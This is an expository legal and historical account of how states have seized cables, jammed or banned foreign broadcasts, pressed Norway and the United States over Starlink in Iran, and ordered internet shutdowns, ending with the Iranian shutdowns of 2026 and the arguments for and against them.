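Denmark tried to limit cable seizures at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, before the tribunal met. It proposed putting the shore ends of cables under the rule for land telegraphs, so that an occupying army would have to return them and pay compensation when the war ended. Britain asked the Danish delegate to withdraw the proposal, saying that the conference had agreed to leave naval matters aside.

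Article 54 of the 1907 Hague Regulations on land warfare adopted a version of the idea. An occupier may not seize or destroy a submarine cable between the occupied territory and a neutral country "except in the case of absolute necessity". Even then, the article requires restoration and compensation when peace is made.

Article 54 is stricter than anything in the telegraph conventions because it requires absolute necessity and does not leave that judgment to the occupier. It also requires restoration of service and payment after a halt, but it does not specify who pays or name a court or other body to test the claim of necessity.

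The article also covers only cables between occupied and neutral territory, not those between two enemy ports or two neutral countries. Even if the article had existed in 1898, it would probably not have helped the Eastern Extension company. Manila was enemy territory in May of that year, but the Americans did not yet occupy it, and the Capiz cable did not reach a neutral country.

The same gap left Britain free to cut Germany's cables in 1914. According to GoCertify's *War and 'Censorship'*, a popular account, the cable ship *Alert* left Dover to do so on 5 August, the day after Britain declared war. *Operations and Organization of United States Naval Radio Service During Neutrality Period*, by the US naval historian Howeth (1963), confirms that the British severed the cables early in the war and forced Germany to rely on radio for its business with other nations. Some of the cables led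 to neutral countries, but Article 54 did not apply to them because Britain was not occupying Germany.

The British government decided to cut Germany's overseas cables and had no duty to warn anyone. Neutral traders who had used the cables had to find another route, often a British cable subject to British censorship. In the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, Germany gave up its rights to a list of its cables, and the victors credited the value of the privately owned ones to its reparations account.

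### Taking over networks at home

On 25 April 1898, the US President ordered the army's chief signal officer, Adolphus Greely, to take possession of the seven cable systems that ended in New York. The takeover was mild, and Greely never occupied the offices. The companies' presidents promised in writing to follow his directions, and staff in each office swore to obey a military censor.

The order took effect only where the United States had control. The two American-controlled companies refused to carry Spanish government telegrams across the Atlantic. British and French companies read the order as covering only their short connections to the United States, and kept carrying Spanish messages over their main cables between British or French territories. The American government accepted this and did not try to coerce them.

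#### Radio from 1914

The United States was neutral when it began to control radio in 1914. President Wilson's order of 5 August, reprinted in The Wireless Age (1914), barred radio stations under American jurisdiction from handling "messages of an unneutral nature" and left enforcement to the Secretary of the Navy. The navy placed censors in commercial stations.

Only the American Marconi company resisted. Its president, John Griggs, asked what legal authority the navy had, and declined an invitation to discuss the question before the Attorney General. Howeth recounts that on 2 September the company's station at Siasconset, Massachusetts, accepted a message from a British cruiser requesting supplies off the coast near New York, and forwarded it without consulting the censor. When the navy demanded an explanation, Griggs replied that the message was lawful and that the navy had no power to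 close the station.

Marconi asked a federal court to stop the navy from interfering. The court dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction, so it never ruled on whether the President had the authority he claimed. The dispute, which had begun over one telegram, led the navy to close the station to all radio messages on 24 September. The navy did not let business resume until 16 January 1915.

The navy handled a station at Tuckerton, New Jersey, differently. After the British cut the German cables, the government took over the station and ran it as a link with Germany. Wilson had ordered control of high-powered stations on 5 September, and the State Department wrote to foreign diplomats on 22 September, according to its *Control over wireless telegraphy*. Censors had to countersign every message, but the link stayed open. Between 27 October 1914 and 30 June 1915 it carried 13,789 paid messages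 and earned a net $38,929.47. The navy held the surplus in trust because the station's ownership was disputed. In July 1915 it also took over a station at Sayville on Long Island and passed that station's revenue to its owners.

When the United States entered the war, Wilson extended control to the whole country. The State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), dated 6 April, let the navy take over any station it needed and close the rest. This time Wilson cited a statute, the Radio Act of 1912.

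#### The ocean cables and Judge Hand

On 16 July 1918 Congress authorised the President to take over cable systems whenever he judged it necessary for national security and defence. Wilson signed a proclamation dated 2 November that covered every ocean cable system American companies owned or controlled and operated. Postmaster General Albert Burleson took possession of the lines on 16 November, five days after the armistice.

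Two companies sued, arguing that the seizure was unnecessary because they already provided the best service the cables could give and the war was effectively over. They maintained that when Congress makes an official's power depend on a fact, a court may at least ask whether a reasonable person could have found that fact.

Learned Hand, a federal district judge in New York, rejected the claim in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Same* (Hand, 1919). He reasoned that Congress could have given the President the cables outright for use in his constitutional duties, just as it gives him money, so it could also let him choose when to take them. Under the resolution, Hand wrote, the President's "conclusion is the single condition". A court could ask only whether cables were suited to some constitutional function of the President, and they plainly were, because he commanded the armed forces and negotiated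 treaties.

The armistice did not change this. Congress had expressly extended the power until peace was declared, and the war legally continued until there was a treaty. American troops were still in Russia, and the President needed secret and rapid communication for the peace negotiations. Hand thought the armistice was a very important new consideration, but that it was for the President rather than judges to weigh.

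Hand wrote that if courts could examine necessity at all, he could think of no allegations better suited than the companies' to raise the question. He accepted that the President might decide wrongly, or even for purposes Congress had not intended, but held that judges could not provide the remedy.

His treatment of older cases shows how much depended on the source of the power. In *Mitchell v. Harmony*, a nineteenth-century Supreme Court case, an officer had seized property under a common-law power that existed only in a real emergency, so a court had to decide whether the emergency was real. But Congress had written the 1918 resolution so that the President's belief in the need was enough. Two laws with the same purpose can therefore give courts very different roles, depending on whether they require an actual danger or only an official's belief in one.

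Hand found it sufficient that the companies could sue for compensation in the Court of Claims, a federal court for claims against the government. In that respect they were far better off than the owner of the Manila cable.

They appealed, and the Supreme Court heard argument in March 1919. Before the justices ruled, the government returned the cables. The companies still wanted a ruling because they feared another seizure and a later claim to the revenue. White (1919), in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson*, wrote for the Court on 9 June that fears about the future were not enough to sustain a case. The Court set aside Hand's decree and ordered a dismissal without prejudice, so the companies could sue again if the government repeated the seizure.

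Hand's decree thus lost its force, but other judges could still use his reasoning. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view a week earlier, in a case about telephone lines seized under the same resolution, when it treated an alleged abuse of the President's discretion as something courts could not review. In a later dispute over landing a cable at Miami Beach, the federal court in *United States v. Western Union* cited Hand to support the view that Congress can let the President alone decide whether a seizure is needed. The court thought that judges would also be unable to review the matter if an attack were imminent, but noted that nobody had suggested the Miami cable had a hostile purpose.

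The outcome was financially satisfactory for the companies because the government had kept the revenue from their lines separate and returned it with the cables within seven months of the seizure. But the return of the cables also ended the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the government should have taken them. Short halts will often escape review in this way if a court requires a live dispute.

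Under Britain's Telegraph Act of 1863, a minister who thought an emergency had arisen could take possession of a company's telegraphs or control its messages, but his warrant lapsed after one week. The Treasury had to compensate the company for lost profit, with arbitration if they could not agree on the sum. The minister could issue a new warrant every week for as long as he judged that the emergency continued, but he had to decide again each time, whereas under the American resolution of 1918 a single decision could last until the peace.

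## Halting a broadcast or satellite service that comes from another country

Governments could stop telegrams because their own clerks had to pass them on, and they could seize cables that came ashore on their territory. Neither method worked on foreign radio. In 1950, a listener in Moscow with a receiver at home could pick up the BBC directly from a transmitter in Britain. The right to suspend an international service, now in Article 35 of the ITU Constitution, was of little use to a government that had no part in carrying the signal.

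A government that wants to halt a foreign broadcast or satellite service without using force has four options. It can ask the state that hosts the transmitter to switch it off, jam the signal, forbid domestic companies to relay the service, or persuade other states to act with it.

### Asking the sending state to stop

In the 1930s governments tried to establish a legal right to ask another state to stop certain broadcasts. On 23 September 1936, at a League of Nations conference in Geneva, states signed the International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace. Each party agreed to prohibit, and if necessary stop, broadcasts from its own territory that incited people elsewhere to acts against the internal order or security of another party. The convention also covered false news and incitement to war, and it applied to both private and state stations.

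The telegraph conventions had let a state halt traffic on its own lines. The 1936 convention instead obliged the transmitting state to halt a broadcast for the benefit of the receiving state.

France and Switzerland both joined the convention in early 1938. If a station in Geneva had then urged French soldiers to mutiny, France could have demanded that Switzerland silence it. Switzerland would first have decided whether the convention covered the programme. If the two governments still disagreed after negotiating, France could have sought a ruling from arbitrators or an international court, but the station might have stayed on the air in the meantime.

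When the Second World War broke out, 22 states were parties to the convention. Germany, Italy and Japan, which ran the largest propaganda campaigns of the period, were not among them. The United States stayed out because of its constitutional protection of free speech, and neither China nor the Soviet Union had ratified it.

The UN tried to update the treaty in the 1950s but gave up for lack of support. The Soviet Union joined in 1983, and East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary followed in 1984. The Netherlands had withdrawn in 1982, and France, Australia and Britain left by 1985. Western governments were broadcasting to Eastern Europe at the time, so they may have feared that communist governments would use the clause on internal order against them, since even an accurate report of a strike could encourage people to join it.

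### Jamming the signal

A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency as the unwanted station, so that receivers within range pick up both. The Soviet Union began jamming the Voice of America, the US government's foreign broadcaster, in 1948, and the BBC soon afterwards. The Soviets used short-range jammers in cities and more distant ones that bounced noise off the upper atmosphere to cover wide areas. Reception was usually better in the countryside, where the city jammers did not reach.

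The Soviet government started and stopped jamming foreign radio stations as political conditions changed. It stopped jamming the BBC and the Voice of America in 1963, resumed in August 1968 when it invaded Czechoslovakia, stopped again in 1973 and resumed in 1980 during the strikes in Poland. It ended its jamming of those two stations in 1987 and of Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that broadcast to the Soviet Union, in 1988.

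In Resolution 424 (V) of December 1950, the UN General Assembly condemned deliberate jamming as a denial of everyone's right to be fully informed regardless of frontiers. It also invited governments to refrain from broadcasts that unfairly attacked or slandered other peoples. The resolution was not binding, and the Soviet Union went on jamming, with interruptions, for almost four decades.

Article 45 of the ITU Constitution forbids radio stations to cause harmful interference to other members' radio services that comply with the Radio Regulations, the ITU's treaty on the use of frequencies. A government therefore cannot justify jamming a compliant foreign station merely by objecting to its programmes. But Article 48 leaves states "their entire freedom" over military radio installations, and they need only prevent harmful interference from these as far as possible. A government that jams from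 an army transmitter can therefore argue that it has broken no rule.

It also matters where the jamming noise is received. In March 2026 an ITU official, introducing a dispute over satellite internet in Iran, mentioned news reports that Iran was jamming reception on its own territory. ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) record his remark that international law did not, strictly speaking, prohibit this. That was a passing comment, not a ruling, and it is hard to reconcile with the General Assembly's 1950 position. Aiming a jammer at the satellite would be different, because it could also cut off users in other countries.

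Radio noise often crosses borders even when it isn't aimed abroad. In mid-2026, Lithuania told the Radio Regulations Board that interference was disrupting satellite navigation, as well as mobile networks near the border with Russia's Kaliningrad region. Russia had not answered Lithuania's reports. At the same meeting, Russia complained of interference with its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025, which it traced to Ukraine. The Board urged Russia to prevent transmissions that could affect navigation receivers in Lithuania, and urged Ukraine to comply with Article 45, according to the ITU's summary of the Board's decisions.

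The meeting also discussed interference that Britain had earlier reported on a BBC short-wave frequency. China had monitored the frequency and heard only the BBC. Britain had checked it daily since 26 March and found that the interference had stopped. The Board thanked both governments for their cooperation and did not say who had caused the interference.

Jamming lets a government block a foreign broadcast without the sending state's cooperation, but it is expensive and imprecise. The jammer has to run for as long as the broadcast does, whereas the sending state could end the broadcast with one order.

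### Banning distribution at home: RT in the European Union

A foreign channel usually reaches most of its audience through local cable companies, internet providers and platforms, and the receiving state has authority over them. The European Union used this authority against RT, a broadcaster funded by the Russian government. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, banned the distribution of five RT channels and of Sputnik, another Russian state outlet.

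The ban took effect the next day. It suspended the outlets' broadcasting licences and prohibited operators from broadcasting their content or helping others to do so, whether by cable, satellite, internet service or video platform. The outlets' staff could still carry out research and interviews in the EU. RT went on broadcasting from Moscow to the rest of the world.

The Council published its reasons in the legal act, arguing that Russia was using the outlets in a campaign of distortion and propaganda that threatened the EU's public order and security. The first ban ran until 31 July 2022, and the Council has extended it repeatedly. It was to remain until the aggression against Ukraine ended and until Russia and its outlets stopped conducting propaganda against the EU and its members. RT France, one of the five channels, could change its programmes but could not end the war, so it could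 not get the ban lifted through its own actions.

RT France was a French company with a French licence, but it was funded from Russia. Because it was based in France, the EU had more power over it than over a station in Moscow, and the company could sue in an EU court. It asked the General Court, which hears challenges to decisions of EU institutions, to annul the ban. Fifteen judges dismissed the case on 27 July 2022, less than five months after the ban began.

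The company argued that only national media regulators could take a channel off the air, that the Council should have heard it first, and that the ban violated its freedom of expression and its freedom to do business. The judges in *RT France v Council* took these points in turn:

- On competence, they held that the Council could act under its foreign-policy powers even though national regulators also had powers over broadcasters. A national regulator could not have produced an immediate and uniform ban across the EU.
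- On the right to be heard, they accepted that the Council could dispense with a prior hearing because of the extreme urgency in the first days of a war. They added that the company had not shown that a hearing would have changed the outcome.
- On freedom of expression, they found that the ban had a legal basis, was temporary and reversible, and pursued legitimate aims. They examined examples of RT France's programmes and concluded that the channel had supported the invasion.
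- On proportionality, they rejected milder measures, such as banning only certain content or requiring a warning banner, as less effective or practically impossible.

This was far more review than any telegraph user received. The company knew why the Council had acted and obtained a reasoned judgment while the ban was still in force. The American cable companies lost their chance of a Supreme Court ruling in 1919, when the government returned their lines. But the court gave the Council wide discretion and reviewed the ban only after it had started. Some press-freedom groups are also worried that the court accepted a ban on a whole channel rather than on particular programmes.

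Despite the EU's ban, RT's material continued to reach European readers through copies of its websites at new addresses. In June 2024, after the EU had banned four more outlets, Russia retaliated by blocking 81 European ones. A state that controls distribution can greatly reduce a foreign service's audience without the sender's help, but it has to keep blocking new routes, and the sending state can block its media in return.

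### Acting through the Security Council

States can also act together. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council order measures short of armed force, including "complete or partial interruption" of postal, telegraphic, radio and other means of communication. The Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It then needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from its five permanent members. Its decisions bind all UN members and prevail over their other treaty obligations, so a state that cut off traffic on the Council's orders would not breach the ITU Constitution.

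The UN Security Council appears never to have ordered a complete interruption of a country's telecommunications. It came closest in March 1970, over the white-minority government of Southern Rhodesia, which had declared independence from Britain. A draft resolution would have required all states to cut relations with the regime, including postal, telegraphic and wireless links. Britain and the United States vetoed it. The American ambassador objected, among other things, to leaving people without the means to travel and communicate. The Council then adopted a resolution requiring states to interrupt transport to and from Rhodesia, but not telecommunications.

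In 1993, the UN Security Council's Resolution 820 banned most services to businesses in the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (Serbia and Montenegro) but exempted telecommunications and post. The Council has been more willing to act against particular broadcasts. In Resolution 1572 of November 2004, it demanded that the authorities of Côte d'Ivoire stop radio and television broadcasts that incited hatred and violence, and it asked UN peacekeepers there to monitor them more closely. It still relied on the Ivorian authorities to take the stations off the air.

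### Radio Mille Collines: the case for stopping a broadcast

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda killed at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, a private station with close ties to the extremists, urged listeners to take part. Its presenters read out names of people to kill, and sometimes their addresses or licence plate numbers. The government that had taken power in April supported the killing, so asking it to silence the station was pointless.

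Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN peacekeepers, wanted the broadcasts jammed. American officials discussed jamming them, destroying the station's antenna and broadcasting counter-messages. When President Clinton's national security adviser raised the question with the Pentagon, Frank Wisner, the under secretary of defense for policy, replied in a memo on 5 May that jamming would be ineffective and expensive.

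Wisner objected that international legal conventions complicated jamming from either the air or the ground, and that Rwanda's mountains would make both less effective. He added that the Pentagon's only suitable aircraft, the Commando Solo, cost about $8,500 per flight hour and was vulnerable enough to need a fairly secure area to operate in. He thought it wiser to use aircraft for relief supplies. Government lawyers also worried that jamming might conflict with broadcasting agreements and with American support for free speech.

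Cost is the weakest of these reasons. At that hourly rate, flying one aircraft around the clock for a hundred days would have cost about $20 million. Additional aircraft and an escort would have raised the cost, but the United States could still have afforded it. The terrain and the danger to the crew were more serious problems, although even jamming that worked only around the capital would have blocked the broadcasts for many listeners.

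The legal objection had some merit, since the station was broadcasting inside Rwanda with its own government's approval. But the Security Council could have authorised jamming under Article 41, and the United States had a permanent seat there. On 17 May the Council imposed an arms embargo on Rwanda, which was then a member and voted against it. In June the Council demanded an end to incitement through the mass media. It did not authorise anyone to jam the station, which stayed on the air until Tutsi-led rebels had defeated the government in July.

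Researchers disagree about how much jamming would have achieved. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with similar villages where hills blocked the signal. In 2014 he estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about a tenth of participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed convicted perpetrators, found in 2007 that face-to-face recruitment mattered more and that the radio's effect was marginal. On either view, jamming probably would not have stopped the genocide, but if Yanagizawa-Drott is even roughly right, it might have saved many lives for a modest sum.

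The United States had the opposite problem from most other states in this history. It had at least a partial means of stopping the broadcasts but doubted its right to use it, and nobody was responsible for resolving that doubt quickly. Three years later, NATO-led troops in Bosnia seized transmitters from Bosnian Serb television over its hostile broadcasts. Those troops were already on the ground and had a peace agreement to rely on.

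### Starlink in Iran

The Starlink dispute is the closest of these cases to a modern online service, because the company can disconnect individual users remotely. SpaceX, an American company, runs the Starlink satellites, which provide internet access through small dishes on the ground. Iran has not licensed the service, but people there use it with dishes that the Iranian government says were smuggled in.

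A Starlink dish transmits as well as receives, so anyone using one in Iran is operating a radio station there. Article 18 of the Radio Regulations requires a transmitting station to have a licence from the government of the country to which it is subject. International rules recognised Iran's right to refuse that licence more clearly than they ever recognised a right to be free of foreign broadcasts. In 1982 the UN General Assembly called for states to get a receiving state's agreement before beaming satellite television at it, but the resolution was not binding and Western states opposed it.

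#### What the rules require

Governments, not companies, register satellite frequencies with the ITU. Norway registered most of Starlink's, with the United States listed as an "associated administration". Article 6 of the ITU Constitution requires member states to make the operators they authorise follow ITU rules.

Resolution 22, which states adopted at a world radiocommunication conference in 2019 and revised in 2023, deals with unauthorised satellite dishes. The state where the dishes are must do what it can to stop their use. The state that registered the satellites must, "to the extent practicable", limit the satellites to serving dishes that the local government has authorised. If the local government cannot stop the use of unauthorised dishes, the registering state must cooperate with it as far as possible.

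Iran took its complaint about Starlink to the Radio Regulations Board, whose twelve members are elected by ITU member states but serve as individuals. The Board first considered it in March 2023, according to ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*. Iran submitted measurements showing that a dish on its territory could connect to an internet exchange abroad. Iran later explained that the subscriptions were registered to addresses outside the country.

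#### What Norway and the United States answered

The two governments replied that Starlink did not sell or activate dishes in Iran, that its contracts prohibited using them there, and that it had disabled the dishes Iran had identified. They said it was impractical to check the location of every dish in the world. According to de Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran*, they also told the ITU that the Iranian government itself might be using the service.

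The Board did not accept that contract terms were enough. It noted that users in Iran received a warning message in English and Persian, so the system could apparently detect their location. Starlink had also disabled unauthorised dishes by location in other countries, and by late 2025 the Board could cite a recent case involving more than 2,500 dishes in one area. The Board repeatedly asked why Starlink could not do the same in Iran and, according to the ITU, received no specific explanation.

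The Board's case is strong on the facts but less certain in law. In 2025 the Board acknowledged that Resolution 22 did not explicitly require a registering state to have the operator locate and disable dishes remotely, but it considered the duty implied wherever the operator could do so. Norway answered that it would not enforce the Board's decisions without an explicit rule.

The United States went further and accused the Board of exceeding its mandate. According to the ITU minutes, it argued that states had deliberately drafted the rules narrowly. It also pointed out that the agenda for the next radiocommunication conference, in 2027, includes an item on such requirements, which would make little sense if states had already agreed to them. That argument is reasonable, although states also negotiate to clarify duties they already have. Board members replied that the ITU Constitution let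 them consider matters that the ordinary rules of procedure could not resolve, and one pointed out that they had only called on governments to comply.

#### A finding without a power to enforce it

In March 2026 the Board concluded that Norway was not complying with its obligations, and it began addressing its requests to the United States as well. A few months earlier it had decided that an associated administration had no obligations under the Radio Regulations, but the United States had since begun using its own frequencies for Starlink, which made it a registering state.

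Iran asked the Board to begin suspending Starlink's frequency registrations. The Board replied that it had no authority to do so for a breach of Resolution 22. One member, E.Y. Fianko, told his colleagues that they had used every measure available to them and had no mandate to enforce their decisions. The Board's strongest step had been to publish the case on a web page, over the objections of Norway and the United States.

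The Board can remove a satellite network's registrations if nobody seems to be using the network, but it cannot suspend a network whose service a country has refused to license. In July 2026 it ordered the removal of the registrations for BLMIT-1, a Chinese satellite network, because China had not answered requests for proof that the network was still operating.

According to the ITU official who introduced the case in March, unauthorised dishes usually cause little trouble. They tend to appear where the operator also sells a licensed service, so ignoring them could lose it money and damage its reputation. SpaceX has no licensed business at risk in Iran.

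The Board also did not decide whether people in Iran should lose the service. Iran claimed that the dishes had aided "terrorist operations", while the United States pointed to protests in Iran and the government's own shutdown of the internet. The ITU official thought much of this was outside the Board's remit. According to the ITU, the Board also declined in July to consider Iran's complaint about the content of Iran International, a Persian-language channel based abroad. Iran's right to license transmitters was enough for the Board to find in its favour, even though enforcing that right could cut off people who had no other connection to the outside world.

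Iran cannot find all the dishes itself, because they are small and portable and the country is large and mountainous. By the July meeting, neither Norway nor the United States had replied to the Board, and the Board repeated its earlier requests. On 4 October Iran summoned the Norwegian ambassador and demanded immediate action, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026). The Board plans to report the difficulties with Resolution 22 to the 2027 conference, where states, including Norway and the United States, could create an explicit duty to disable unauthorised dishes.

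## Internet shutdowns: how the power is used and what it achieves

Iran's government controls almost every connection between Iranians and the rest of the world except Starlink, whose satellites it cannot switch off. Between January and May 2026, it shut down the connections it controls for more than 100 days. Governments that shut down the internet usually say they are preventing violence, attacks or cheating in exams. Some of these dangers are real, but there is little evidence that shutdowns reduce them, and shutdowns can do great harm.

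### From the order to the outage

A shutdown usually starts with an order from a minister, regulator or security agency to the companies that run the networks. Their operating licences or the telecommunications law typically oblige them to comply. A company that refuses may lose its licence, and its local employees may be arrested.

Engineers then carry out the order in one or more ways:

- They withdraw routes. Networks announce to one another which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to. When an operator withdraws its announcements, networks elsewhere no longer know where to send data meant for its customers.
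- They discard traffic. The operator keeps announcing its routes but drops the data that arrives, so anyone who monitors only the announcements sees nothing wrong.
- They cut mobile data, in one district or across the country. Calls may still work, and so may fixed lines in homes and offices.
- They block particular platforms. When a phone looks up the address of a banned app, the network can return a false one, or equipment along the route can read the name of the site and break the connection.
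- They slow the service until people can hardly use it.

A shutdown is easier when few companies have to cooperate. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) explains that Iran's international traffic passes through two main gateways and that the state owns the larger one, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. The state can therefore cut off the customers of many operators at once. According to Arab News' *Egypt scraps Mubarak ruling over telecoms shutdown*, Egypt's four main internet providers each had to act in 2011, and they did so almost simultaneously.

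### Counting shutdowns

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), written for the digital-rights organisation Access Now, records at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together just over half the total. Pakistan had 20, Russia 19, Iran 11 and Tanzania 8.

Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries. Sixty-four accompanied protests or political instability, 12 accompanied elections, and 11 were meant to stop cheating in exams. The categories overlap, since six of the election shutdowns also involved protests.

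A single shutdown in the total can cover many separate disruptions. Togo has one entry for 2025, although its authorities blocked five online services after protests in June and also slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day from 1 July to 5 September. Exam shutdowns count once per exam period, so Iraq's six entries of this kind cover 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. The Russian monitoring group Na Svyazi instead counts each local cut to mobile internet separately, and it recorded more than 2,000 in July 2025 alone.

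Counting days instead of events changes the ranking of countries. The Internet Society (2026) found that China spent the most days under a shutdown between 2019 and 2025, because of one very long case. India has had many shutdowns, but almost all affect only districts or smaller areas.

The totals are also incomplete. Rosson and Anthonio rely on technical measurements, news reports and personal accounts, and expect to have missed some cases. Outside India, where the law requires shutdown orders to be published, governments publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests. The Internet Society notes that deliberate shutdowns are becoming harder to distinguish from other disruptions.

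Some shutdowns come from someone other than the affected people's own government. In Myanmar, resistance forces have restricted the internet too. Rosson and Anthonio attribute 18 of the 2025 shutdowns to perpetrators outside the affected territory. In one, Cameroon cut its own service and disrupted the connection of the neighbouring Central African Republic, which depended on Cameroon's.

### Egypt, January 2011

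On 20 January 2011, Egyptian Prime Minister Ahmed Nazif met ministers and security chiefs to prepare for protests against President Hosni Mubarak planned for 25 January. *Isolation*, Ramadan's 2018 report for Egypt's Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression, uses court papers and leaked security documents to reconstruct what followed.

The ministers revived an "emergency room" where officials worked with representatives of the three mobile companies. The government had first set it up during a strike in April 2008 and used it to rehearse cutting communications then and again in October 2010. The ministers based their legal authority on Article 67 of the 2003 telecommunications law, which let state authorities take control of networks in a natural disaster, a general mobilisation or any other situation related to national security.

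On 25 January, the first day of the protests, the interior minister, Habib al-Adly, had service cut around Tahrir Square in Cairo. On 27 January he ordered a nationwide internet shutdown from that evening, and a one-day halt to mobile service in Greater Cairo, Alexandria, Suez and Gharbeya from the next morning. The providers cut the internet late that night, except for Noor, which stayed online until 31 January because the stock exchange used it.

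Vodafone, a British company with one of Egypt's three mobile networks, complied. In its first statement, reproduced in the Los Angeles Times' *Egypt orders mobile phone carriers to suspend service* (2011), it said that Egyptian law gave the authorities the right to issue the order and that "we are obliged to comply with it". According to Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011), it later argued that the authorities could have closed the network themselves, and that restoring service would then have taken much longer. That may well be true, but the mobile companies had sat in the emergency room during the rehearsals, so they had at least some warning that such an order might come.

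Vodafone's voice service returned on 29 January. The internet returned on 2 February, after an outage of about five days, and text messaging returned on 6 February. Meanwhile, the protests had grown and spread to other parts of the country, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

#### The fines and the appeal

The Egyptian Center for Housing Rights, a campaign group, sued Mubarak, his ministers and the telecommunications companies in March 2011. On 28 May an administrative court ordered Adly to pay 300 million Egyptian pounds, Mubarak 200 million and Nazif 40 million. The total of 540 million pounds was about $91 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mubarak, other former Egypt officials fined $91 million for blocking cellphones, Internet* (2011). The court cleared the other defendants, including the companies.

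The judges concluded that the officials had acted to keep Mubarak in office and had used national security as a cover. They based the amount on published estimates of the economic damage. The money was to go to the state treasury, so the people who had lost their service would receive none of it.

In a final ruling on 24 March 2018, the Supreme Administrative Court annulled the fines. It relied on an earlier criminal judgment and on witnesses who had testified that "hidden hands" were trying to sabotage the country, according to Egypt Independent's *Supreme Court clears Mubarak, Adly, Nazif over communications blackout during 2011 revolt*. The witnesses included officers of the National Security Agency, who had an obvious interest in the outcome.

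### Iran, February to May 2026

Iran has changed its methods over several nationwide shutdowns. Aceto and colleagues describe the first four shutdowns in the table. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measures both 2026 shutdowns.

| Start | Length | Main method | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | About 6 days | Withdrawing many routes | Mobile and fixed lines |
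| September 2022 | About 2 weeks | Nightly cuts to mobile networks | Mobile only, with fixed lines left on |
| June 2025 | About 2 weeks | Filtering at the national gateway | International traffic down by about 90% |
| January 2026 | About 17 days | Discarding traffic at the gateway | International traffic and, at first, domestic services and landlines |
| February 2026 | About 87 days | Discarding traffic at the gateway | International traffic |

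The last of these began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found signs of partial restrictions that day and a full shutdown on 1 March. Iranian authorities called the shutdown a military necessity, according to the Associated Press article *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). The country's population of about 90 million had only just begun to regain access after the January shutdown.

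Daily scans from abroad found about 935,000 devices in Iran at the start of January, but only about 10,000 to 11,000 in late March and early April, the lowest sustained level. Even the lower count overstates how many devices were still connected through the Iranian gateway, because some reached the internet through foreign networks. Iran's domestic network kept running, although users complained of poor service and heavy censorship.

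#### Who stayed online

Senior officials kept their access through "white" SIM cards that bypassed the restrictions. The German broadcaster DW cited reports of more than 50,000 such cards. Government spokeswoman Fatemeh Mohajerani said the state was offering connections to "those who can better deliver the message", according to Iran International.

In April the government disclosed a second exemption, for businesses. The Supreme National Security Council, Iran's top security body, had approved a temporary scheme called "Internet Pro", according to Reuters' *Iran eases internet curbs for businesses as blackout enters third month* (2026). A researcher told DW that many of the scheme's users still needed a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises where traffic is going, to open Instagram, X or YouTube. The telecommunications regulator said some operators had broken the scheme's rules.

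The exemptions make the security argument harder to assess. A government that fears foreign hackers might reasonably close all but a few essential connections, but exempting people for their ability to deliver its message is unrelated to that threat.

The government began restoring access on 26 May, as negotiators appeared to be approaching a more lasting truce. Two days later, connectivity had returned to about 86% of its level before the cutoff, but traffic to only about 40%, according to Associated Press. Mohajerani had said in April that the internet would change once "relevant authorities" declared the situation normal, which gave users neither a date nor a condition they could check.

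On 30 September an Iranian deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead, according to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026). A government that loses control of one means of communication may turn to a less targeted measure that does more harm.

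### The case for shutting down

Some of the dangers that governments cite are well documented.

Rumours and incitement online can lead to violence. Sri Lanka blocked Facebook and other platforms during anti-Muslim riots in March 2018, and two years later Facebook apologised for its part in the unrest. The best evidence of a link between online posts and violence comes from Germany. In a 2021 paper, the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks on refugees rose more in towns where more people used it. This pattern weakened or disappeared during Facebook and internet outages. The outages were accidental, so they are unlikely to have coincided with periods that were calm for other reasons. The result suggests that an interruption can prevent some violence, but a short technical fault in Germany differs greatly from a government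 blackout during a riot, when people also need to know which streets are safe.

Attackers can also use the networks. Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) reports that Russia has cut mobile internet in many regions over alleged drone threats. A drone can carry a mobile modem and send video to its pilot over the local network, and Ukraine reportedly steered drones this way when it struck Russian air bases in June 2025. A brief local cut while drones are in the air is therefore a plausible defence, though not against drones that follow a programmed route. The threat can hardly justify a cut that lasts for weeks.

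Iran made a similar argument in June 2025, saying it was deterring Israeli cyberattacks. But in September 2026 its first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that restricting access was ineffective and weakened the state's control over security, because so many people used VPNs to get around the blocks, according to Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*. He was talking mainly about everyday website blocking, so his remarks apply less clearly to a total shutdown.

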